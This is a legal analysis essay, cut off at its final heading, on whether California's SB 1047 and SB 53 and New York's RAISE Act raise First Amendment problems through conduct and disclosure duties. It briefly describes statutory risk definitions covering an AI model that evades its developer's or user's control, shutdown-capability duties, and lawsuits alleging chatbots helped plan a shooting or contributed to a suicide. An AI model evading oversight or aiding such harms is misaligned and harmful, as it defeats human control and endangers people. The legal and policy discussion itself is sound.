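# Safety mandates, transparency duties and the First Amendment in state frontier AI laws

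## The three laws, and how courts decide whether a rule regulates speech

State frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies building the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The laws' sponsors want to prevent rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A legislature can impose two kinds of duty to do this. Conduct duties require a company to do, or refrain from doing, something other than speaking. For example, a company might have to test a model, keep the ability to shut it down, or hold it back if it is too dangerous. Disclosure duties require a company to publish information or report it to an authority.

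The choice matters because the First Amendment forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. Courts apply it to the states as well as to Congress, and to laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, relied on conduct duties, and a rule against releasing code or models can be challenged as a restriction on speech. The laws that followed rely on disclosure duties, which can be challenged as compelled speech. Did the states replace one free speech problem with another, and is the new one worse?

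California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He signed its successor, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed conditionally on 19 December 2025, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the condition that legislators promptly amend it. A New York Law Journal article (2025) described the RAISE Act as one such bill and said the result goes no further in substance than SB 53. In her signing memorandum, quoted in the law firm bulletin Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026),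 Hochul criticized the original for imposing "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Even the amended act mixes the two kinds of duty. According to another law firm's summary, Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026), the largest developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their safety frameworks. Only the duty to publish is plainly about speech, so a court has to ask whether each duty regulates speech, not whether the law as a whole does.

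### Conduct or speech

If a rule regulates only conduct, the First Amendment does not apply, and the rule need only be a rational way of addressing a problem. This standard, called rational basis review, favors the state. But a Congressional Research Service report, *Assessing Commercial Disclosure*, warns that speech and conduct can be hard to tell apart and that the Supreme Court has not often upheld a challenged law on the ground that it regulates only conduct.

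The classic case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). In March 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft registration card on the steps of a Boston courthouse, and a jury convicted him under a federal law against knowingly destroying such cards. The Court found that the law on its face dealt with "conduct having no connection with speech". It applied equally to a man who shredded his card in private and one who burned it before a crowd, and the Court likened it to a ban on destroying driving licences or tax records. But O'Brien had burned his card to protest the war. The Court was willing to assume that this brought the First Amendment into play, applied an intermediate test (described below), and still upheld the conviction.

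The Supreme Court most recently addressed the line between regulating speech and regulating conduct in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to practise conversion therapy on minors, and it defended the law as a regulation of treatment. The counsellor who sued only talked to her clients. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the law regulated speech as applied to her, regardless of what Colorado called it or how much conduct it also covered. A state can avoid strict review of a law that affects speech in two situations. The first is when the speech is closely tied to unlawful conduct, as an offer to sell contraband is. The second is when the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires is applied to a protester burning a flag.

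A developer can meet a duty to test its model before release without saying anything, but it can meet a duty to publish the results only by speaking, on a subject the state has picked. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018) (NIFLA), the Supreme Court majority reasoned that an order to deliver a particular message alters the content of the speaker's speech and is therefore content-based, the kind of speech rule courts trust least. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, apply this to AI and conclude that a law that makes a company publish information about its products regulates the company's speech. If *Chiles* means what it seems to mean, putting that duty inside a safety statute does not turn it into a regulation of conduct.

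The Supreme Court accepts informed-consent rules, such as those requiring surgeons to explain risks before operating, because they attach to a medical procedure that would be an assault without the patient's consent. A state might argue that publication is likewise one step in the safety work. But the notice in NIFLA did not qualify as informed consent because clinics had to give it whether or not anyone was having a procedure, and a safety document posted online for the general public has a similar weakness. Rules aimed at conduct are also open to challenge, since a developer can argue that the model it is barred from releasing is itself expression.

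### The levels of scrutiny

Once a court decides that a rule regulates speech, it must choose which First Amendment test to apply, and that choice often determines the outcome.

Strict scrutiny is the default for content-based rules. The state must prove that its law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling state interest, and in *Chiles* the Supreme Court repeated an older remark that laws rarely pass this test. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would have been a harder case, because the Court has sometimes been less strict where it saw no real danger of officials suppressing ideas. A state defending a neutral reporting duty will surely quote her, although she wrote for only two justices.

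Intermediate scrutiny is a name for two different tests. The *O'Brien* test is for conduct with an expressive side. A regulation passes if

1. it lies within the government's constitutional power;
2. it furthers an important or substantial interest;
3. that interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression; and
4. the incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to the interest.

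The third condition does most of the sorting. A state that wants a message stopped, or a message delivered, cannot easily meet it.

The other middle test governs commercial speech and comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). During the fuel shortage of 1973, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop advertising that promoted electricity use, and it kept the ban after the shortage eased. The Court first asked whether the speech concerned lawful activity and was not misleading, because the First Amendment does not protect commercial speech otherwise. It then asked whether the state's interest was substantial, whether the ban directly advanced that interest, and whether the ban was more extensive than necessary. The Court agreed that conserving energy was a substantial interest but struck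 down the ban.

The Court gave practical reasons for protecting commercial speech less: sellers know their own products and can check what they say about them, and the profit motive makes their speech hard to deter. It defined commercial speech both as "expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience" and as speech that proposes a commercial transaction, and the two definitions do not quite match. An advertisement fits both, but a company's account of how it guards the public against catastrophe fits neither very well, and much of the litigation over disclosure laws is about how to treat speech that fits the definitions so poorly.

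Zauderer review is the lenient test, the one a state defending a disclosure duty hopes courts will apply. It comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio rule for lawyers who advertised that clients would pay only if they won. The rule required those lawyers to add that clients might still owe some fees and costs. Sokhansanj and Arnold write that, under the test, a required disclosure must be purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws reviewed under this test survive. If a disclosure does not qualify for it, some courts then apply the *Central Hudson* test; if the speech is not commercial, strict scrutiny applies. Judges disagree about whether Zauderer applies beyond misleading advertising, and the question is now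 before a federal appeals court in xAI's challenge to a California AI law.

### What NIFLA did to "uncontroversial"

NIFLA concerned crisis pregnancy centres, which try to persuade women not to have abortions. A California law required licensed centres to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, with a telephone number. Unlicensed centres had to post a notice that they were unlicensed. The Supreme Court found, by five votes to four, that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

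The licensed notice was accurate, but the NIFLA majority held that Zauderer did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and because one of those services was abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Earlier courts applying the phrase "factual and uncontroversial" had looked only at whether the disclosure was true, according to *The Demise of Zauderer* (Stenz, 2019, *Minnesota Law Review*). After NIFLA, a true statement can fall outside Zauderer because of its subject. The majority did not say whether a controversial topic would have been enough to rule out Zauderer if the clinics had been describing their own services, so later courts have had to guess.

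Courts differ on whether scientific disagreement makes a required disclosure "controversial." Sokhansanj and Arnold recount that in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's rule that shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. People disputed the danger of the radiation, but the rule did not make retailers take sides in a heated political fight. Yet courts have since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide (a chemical in some cooked foods) and glyphosate (a weedkiller) because scientists disagreed about the risk. If scientific disagreement alone makes a statement controversial, required disclosures about the dangers of frontier AI may be hard to defend, because researchers disagree widely about those dangers.

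The majority did say that it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible" or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. An AI disclosure law is too new to have been "long considered permissible", so its defenders have to rely on the language about commercial products.

The ruling on the unlicensed notice is less famous but may matter as much. The Court assumed that Zauderer applied and found that California would probably still lose. Even under that lenient test, the state must prove that the harm is "potentially real not purely hypothetical" and that it requires no more disclosure than is reasonably necessary. California had shown no evidence that women mistook the centres for licensed clinics, and it had dictated the exact wording of the notice, in 48-point type at the entrance and, depending on the county, in several languages. Frontier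 AI laws aim to prevent disasters that have mostly not happened, so challengers will call those harms hypothetical, and a state will need a record showing why they are not.

### One saw, three rules

Suppose a company sells a cheap table saw with no blade guard, and a state passes three rules about it.

| Rule | Likely test | What the state has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one may sell the saw | Rational basis review | A rational link to fewer injuries | Stands |
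| The saw must carry a label: "No blade guard. Contact can sever fingers." | Zauderer review | The label is factual, uncontroversial and brief, and the injuries are real | Stands |
| The maker must publish a yearly essay on what cheap power tools do to society | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and no less burdensome way to serve it | Probably falls |

Small changes in the facts can change which test applies. If the maker sold the saw as a protest against safety regulation, a court might apply *O'Brien* to the sales ban. The ban would still pass, because preventing injuries has nothing to do with the message. If the state allowed the saw but banned advertisements for it, *Central Hudson* would govern, and a judge would ask whether a warning in the advertisement could be enough. If the label said that the saw's dust causes a disease, and the studies conflicted, the maker would cite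 the acrylamide and glyphosate cases.

The essay requirement is the hardest to defend. The essay is by design a comment on a public issue, and in *Central Hudson* the Supreme Court distinguished a utility's advertising from its direct comments on public issues, which get full protection. That weakens any argument that the essay is commercial speech because buyers want to read it. The requirement is also harder to justify because the state could write the essay itself, an alternative that counted heavily against California in *NIFLA*.

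The disclosures developers must publish about AI models fall between a product label and an essay. A test score is close to a label, while a company's account of how it judges the chance of catastrophe, and why it finds that chance acceptable, is closer to an essay. Sokhansanj and Arnold draw the same distinction when they advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to tie those facts to the product.

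### Speech exposure

A duty's speech exposure is its risk under the First Amendment, and it has four parts:

1. whether a court would review the duty as a speech rule at all;
2. how strict that review would be;
3. what chance the duty has of surviving it;
4. what else falls if the duty fails.

These factors can't be combined into a single score. A duty that faces strict scrutiny but that no other provision depends on may worry a state less than one that faces a milder test but that half the statute depends on.

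Much of the evidence on the third part comes from preliminary injunctions, orders that block enforcement of a law while the case continues. A judge grants one partly on a prediction that the challenger will win, so the ruling is not final. Both *NIFLA* and *Chiles* reached the Supreme Court at this stage, and in *NIFLA* the Court expressly left open the possibility that California could later gather enough evidence to save the unlicensed notice.

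The fourth part concerns severability, which is whether the rest of a statute survives when a court strikes down one piece of it. Courts generally ask whether the remainder can work alone and whether the legislature would have wanted it to. If the three saw rules were in one act, a court could strike down the essay requirement and leave the ban and the label requirement in place. A further rule that the maker must carry out any safety measures it promised in the essay would be less likely to survive, because without the essay there would be no promises to carry out.

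## SB 1047: duties to test, to keep a shutdown capability and to answer for harm

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so no court ever tested it, and every claim about whether it violated the First Amendment is a prediction. Many of those predictions concerned drafts that legislators later rewrote. The relevant text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled version that both houses approved and sent to the governor.

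The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, plus some expensive modifications of those models. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following, or something of comparable severity:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
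- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

### What developers had to do

Before training began, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training run and any models and derivatives (copies and modified versions) that the developer controlled. The developer did not have to be able to shut down copies that strangers had downloaded.

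The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure and follow it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, to add safeguards. In judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how good the protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks.

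The bill also barred a developer from making a model available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same clause limited private use of such a model to training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. The developer judged the risk itself and did not need any agency's approval.

The Attorney General could sue over violations. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an amendment requested by the AI company Anthropic meant that the state could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. But the final text applied a condition of that kind to civil penalties and not to injunctions or damages, which it listed separately. On a plain reading, the Attorney General could therefore have asked a court to stop a release before anyone was hurt. Civil penalties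 required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

### The speech SB 1047 already compelled

SB 1047 also made developers write a great deal.

| Document | Who received it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | The public and the Attorney General, with redactions | Protections, testing procedure, conditions for a shutdown |
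| Audit report | The public and the Attorney General, with redactions | An outside auditor's assessment of compliance |
| Statement of compliance | The Attorney General, within 30 days of first release and then yearly | A senior officer's assessment of the harms the model might cause |
| Incident report | The Attorney General, within 72 hours | Any safety incident affecting the model |

The protocol was the forerunner of the frontier AI framework that later laws require. The bill set nine requirements for it. For example, the protocol had to describe in detail when the developer would carry out a full shutdown, and how testing addressed the possibility that someone would use the model to build another dangerous one. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and had to publish a new copy within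 30 days of any material change.

The compliance statement required more opinion than the protocol did. A senior officer had to assess "the nature and magnitude" of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, and the risk that following the protocol would not prevent them. This resembles the essay on cheap power tools, the requirement in the table saw example that a court would probably strike down. But the officer had to send the statement to the Attorney General and did not have to publish it. The bill exempted the protocol and the audit report from public records requests but did not expressly exempt the statement, so the statement was less certain to stay confidential.

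The later laws kept a version of SB 1047's compulsory safety document and dropped most of the conduct duties around it. SB 1047's publication requirement was open to challenge as compelled speech, but little else in the bill depended on it. If a court had struck it down, developers could still have tested their models, kept a shutdown capability and held back dangerous releases under an unpublished protocol.

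At least one critic raised that challenge at the time. Jess Miers, a law professor and former lawyer for the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued in Techdirt's *SB 1047* that mandatory reporting chills expression, because companies become more guarded when they expect regulators to read their disclosures. She gave this argument much less space than the harm she expected to AI development. Most of the free speech argument over SB 1047 was about code and models.

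### The objections, and the drafts they addressed

Opponents were often arguing against different bills. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August alone.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed the bill's 20 March version, which was much stricter than the final one. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, it had to be able to shut the model down, which the committee read as covering every copy on every computer, and it could not start training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A court could order a developer to delete a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model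 turns inputs into outputs. The final text contained no certification under penalty of perjury, no Frontier Model Division and no express power to order deletion.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, made the fullest case that code is speech. *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (Rinehart, 2024), written in May about one of the bill's spring drafts, relied on two challenges to federal export controls on encryption software. In *Bernstein v. United States*, brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, the Ninth Circuit recognized code as a form of speech. In *Junger v. Daley*, brought by a law professor who wanted to post his encryption programs online, the Sixth Circuit called source code "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas". The argument is that if source code is speech, model weights are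 too, and a state that stops a developer from sharing them is censoring a publication.

These precedents are weaker than they look. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel and never issued a replacement. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects code but said intermediate scrutiny should apply to its regulation, because code also makes computers do things. Both cases concerned source code that a person had written and other programmers could read.

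Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* called the bill an "unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech". It addressed an earlier version that still included the perjury certification and the Frontier Model Division. It cited *Reno v. ACLU* and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* for the claim that programming languages are protected speech, but *Reno* was about indecent material online and *Brown* was about selling violent video games to children. *Bernstein*, which concerned source code, would have supported the claim better.

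A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, typically through a licensing system or an injunction, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. The export rules in *Bernstein* fitted this description because Bernstein needed a licence to publish. SB 1047 did not fit it, since the final text did not make anyone ask permission. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) also denied that the June version created a licensing regime. A law that forbids a release and punishes violations afterwards can still violate the First Amendment, but courts don't apply the special presumption against prior restraints to it. If weights are speech, however, a court order forbidding a developer to publish its weights would have been a textbook prior restraint.

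The objection about outputs is that limiting what a model can produce limits expression. Miers compared generative AI services to social media platforms, which she regards as speech products whose operators have editorial discretion. She wrote while the bill was on Newsom's desk but used terms from earlier drafts, such as "positive safety determination". FIRE, a free speech advocacy group, has since developed the argument in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*. It contends that developers make protected choices when they select training data, fine-tune a model, write its standing instructions or filter its answers. On that view, requiring developers to add safeguards amounts to ordering them to edit. The AI company xAI made a related argument when it sued Colorado in April 2026. According to the R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over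 China*, xAI claims that Colorado's AI law violates the First Amendment by pressuring developers to alter training.

### The reply from Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein

In the best-known reply, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy but agreed that it was probably constitutional. They addressed the version that the state Senate passed in May, which required a developer either to certify that it could reasonably exclude extremely hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against their misuse.

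They argue first that a machine learning process, not a human, produces the weights, and that no human can read them. The Supreme Court treats conduct as communicative when someone means it to convey a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it. In their view, a file of weights meets neither condition.

They then consider a model's outputs. A video game with a story expresses something its makers had in mind, but developers build a general model to produce almost anything, including opinions its engineers reject and facts they don't know, such as the mating habits of the western corn rootworm. Salib and colleagues conclude that such a model is better understood as a tool for expression. Tools get some protection, and the three agree that a state could not forbid models to criticize the government, but the protection is weaker than for speech itself.

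If that is right, an *O'Brien*-type test applies. Preventing mass casualties is plainly a substantial interest. The bill restricted models because of what they could do, and the state did not have to choose the least restrictive rule. Salib and colleagues compare the bill to a burn ban that incidentally interferes with a protest. They accept that a version of the bill could fail the test, for example if officials rejected every certification without reading it. As a fallback, in case weights or outputs are partly expressive, they point out that courts already apply intermediate scrutiny to software that defeats copyright protection, and that the Supreme Court has allowed restrictions on speech that is integral to crime or that materially assists foreign terrorists.

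The argument about weights seems strong and does not depend on the certification scheme that legislators later removed. The argument about outputs is weaker. The final bill's definition of critical harm included cyberattacks for which a model gave "precise instructions", and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In those cases the danger comes from what the model tells someone. Salib accepts in his own law review article that effective safety rules must limit what AI systems "say", and he defends such rules by arguing that outputs are not protected speech. If a court held that outputs are protected, the state would have trouble showing that its interest was unrelated to expression.

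The terrorism precedent, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), also helps California less than the government's win in that case suggests. The Supreme Court applied a stricter test than *O'Brien* because the forbidden assistance consisted of speech. *Chiles* also supports a stricter test. California's best answer would be that the counsellor in *Chiles* was a person speaking to her clients, whereas nobody intends to say anything when a model outputs instructions for making a pathogen.

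Salib and colleagues answered what they saw as the two main First Amendment objections, one about model weights and the other about model outputs. Neither objection is about compelled speech, so even if they are right on every point, their reply defends the duties that later laws mostly dropped but not the duty to publish a safety document.

### How exposed each conduct duty was

The shutdown duty involved the least speech. A company can build an off switch without saying anything, and the final text required one only for systems the company controlled. Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, wrote after the bill had passed that mandating a kill switch "inherently involves the First Amendment". In support, he cited an earlier argument by John Villasenor of Brookings that developers may have a constitutional right to train models on lawfully acquired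 data. That argument, which Rinehart had described as untested, applies much more to a ban on training than to a requirement that companies be able to stop a system.

The objection had more force against earlier drafts. A developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so requiring that ability would in effect have banned open release. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI. Brookings found the June wording ambiguous about whether the duty covered downloaded copies, and said that the last amendments settled the question by limiting the duty to models the developer controlled. The issue has returned because Representative Ted Lieu and others have proposed a federal AI Kill Switch Act, which a commentary from the University of Florida (2026) criticizes as policy inspired by science fiction. The act's vulnerability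 to a First Amendment challenge will depend heavily on whether it covers copies outside the developer's control.

Testing is also conduct. Recording the results involves writing, but the company could keep the records in its own files. The duty to take reasonable care over safeguards is harder to classify. One common safeguard is to train a model to refuse certain requests, and a judge who accepted FIRE's view would call that a restriction on content. But the bill did not prescribe any particular safeguard, and a developer could also rely on measures such as screening customers. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most, and the duty would have a good chance of surviving.

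The bar on release was the provision most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access through its own servers can filter answers, watch for misuse and cut off customers, so it has ways to reduce the risk and then release the model. A company loses those controls when it publishes the weights. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and it conceded that the bill would make open release harder if a jury found such a release careless. For a sufficiently dangerous model, the bar could amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

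Groups that favor open models see that as the central First Amendment problem. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to a federal inquiry into open models, argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict their publication and use. But the bar mostly affected raw weights, which have the weakest claim to be anyone's expression, and this weakens the groups' position. The bar also covered private use, as the draft card law in *O'Brien* did, which helps the state.

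Two Supreme Court rulings since the veto would have helped California. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's aim of keeping China from collecting the data of some 170 million Americans. So a law can take a popular channel for speech off the market if the reason is unrelated to the message. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and deferred to Congress on national security, and a state could not count on the same deference. Preventing data collection is also less related to the content of speech than preventing a model from giving bioweapon instructions.

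In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the law restricted children's access to material they have no right to see and burdened adults only incidentally. California could have argued by analogy that SB 1047 targeted help with mass murder and that any burden on a model's innocent uses was incidental. The analogy is imperfect because the First Amendment has no settled exception for dangerous technical information, as it has long had for material that is obscene for minors.

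Courts have not settled whether AI output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blames a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the suit on free speech grounds. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output, as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains. A developer challenging a bar on releasing a model would rely on that part of the ruling, since it would let the developer argue on behalf of users even if nobody counts as the speaker.

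The order is weak authority for either side. It came early in the case, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the order. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) says her view is contrary to both law and logic.

More recently, on 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts algorithmic social media feeds for minors. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he found that a feed built from a user's own behavior reflects the user's interests and does not express the platform's views. A chatbot's answer to a user's question is arguably similar, though a chatbot composes new text instead of arranging other people's posts. The judge was also ruling only on a preliminary injunction.

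Civil actions raise the same issues after harm has occurred, because an award of damages is also government action. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that an encyclopedia described as safe. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because the threat of liability would deter people from sharing ideas. A developer sued over instructions its model had given would cite *Winter*. The state could cite it too, because the court suggested that software that fails to work as designed might count as a product, unlike the ideas in a book.

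Courts may end up dividing these cases by how the harm happened. In June 2026 a California trial judge let stand a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. The judge reasoned that the jury could hold the companies liable for the design of their platforms, as distinct from the content on them. FIRE itself accepts that an AI agent that takes actions may raise different First Amendment questions from a chatbot that gives information. On that approach, California would have had a fairly safe case against the developer of a model that broke into a power grid by itself, and a riskier one if the model had told a person how to do it. A claim of the second kind is now before a federal court. Capriel (2026), in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, reports that a woman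 whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She disputes the company's First Amendment defense.

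## SB 53: duties to publish a safety framework and model reports

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law replaced most of the earlier bill's conduct duties with disclosure duties. California might have made this change to avoid the argument that code and models are speech, although the people responsible gave other reasons in public.

### Why California changed course

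In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring where and how people used a model, and he wanted any replacement to rest on empirical evidence. He accepted conduct duties in principle, writing that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. The message does not mention the First Amendment, and its closest reference is to California's "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom".

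Politics probably mattered too. In *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, Gluck (2024) described staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. In his veto message, Newsom boasted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted outside experts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticized SB 1047's kill switch, was one of its three leaders. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, argued for transparency on the grounds that developers know the most about what their models can do, and that policymakers and outside experts need that knowledge.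 The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, quotes the report's comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

In April 2025, SB 53 covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By July, it also required developers to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would "demonstrate that safety does not stifle success". The committee called the bill "very light-touch" and explained later cuts to it as concessions to opponents. Anthropic supported the bill and welcomed its use of disclosure in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

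None of them claimed that disclosure was constitutionally safer. The committee printed the trade groups' objections at length, and these concern trade secrets, deadlines and penalties, not free speech. Legislators knew that a technology bill could fail on First Amendment grounds. In July 2025 the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reported that several legislators with other bills expected difficult challenges in federal court. In 2024, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, the Ninth Circuit had blocked a California law that made social media companies report on their content moderation. After that ruling, a lawyer looking for constitutional safety would have been unlikely to choose mandatory reports. Someone may have advised privately that disclosure was safer, but the reasons given in public were political and practical.

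The shutdown duty shows how the approach changed. According to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Wiener agreed that developers would have to disclose whether they could fully shut down a model under their control, but would not have to be able to do so. The final law dropped the disclosure requirement as well.

### Who must publish, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. So the law still selects developers by size, which is close to what Newsom had criticized.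 The trade groups pointed this out and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
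- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Large frontier developers must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
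2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying mitigations (safeguards) based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
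8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes;
10. managing risks from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The transparency report is shorter and applies to every frontier developer. On or before the release of a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under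 its framework. It can put all this in a system card or model card, the document that developers commonly publish with a new model. The law's provisions on incident reports, confidential risk summaries and whistleblowers do not require publication.

Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The trade groups objected to the requirement to give reasons, which also compels a small amount of speech.

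SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest and reasonable prediction that turns out wrong is not a violation.

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. That is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. Smaller developers therefore have less reason to challenge the duty in court.

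Under the act's severability clause, if a court strikes down one provision or one application of it, the rest stays in force wherever it can work without the part struck down. A court could therefore block the required risk summaries but leave the required release dates and usage restrictions in place. If a court struck down the duty to write a framework, the clause would do less to preserve the duty to follow one.

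### Fact, practice, forecast and judgment

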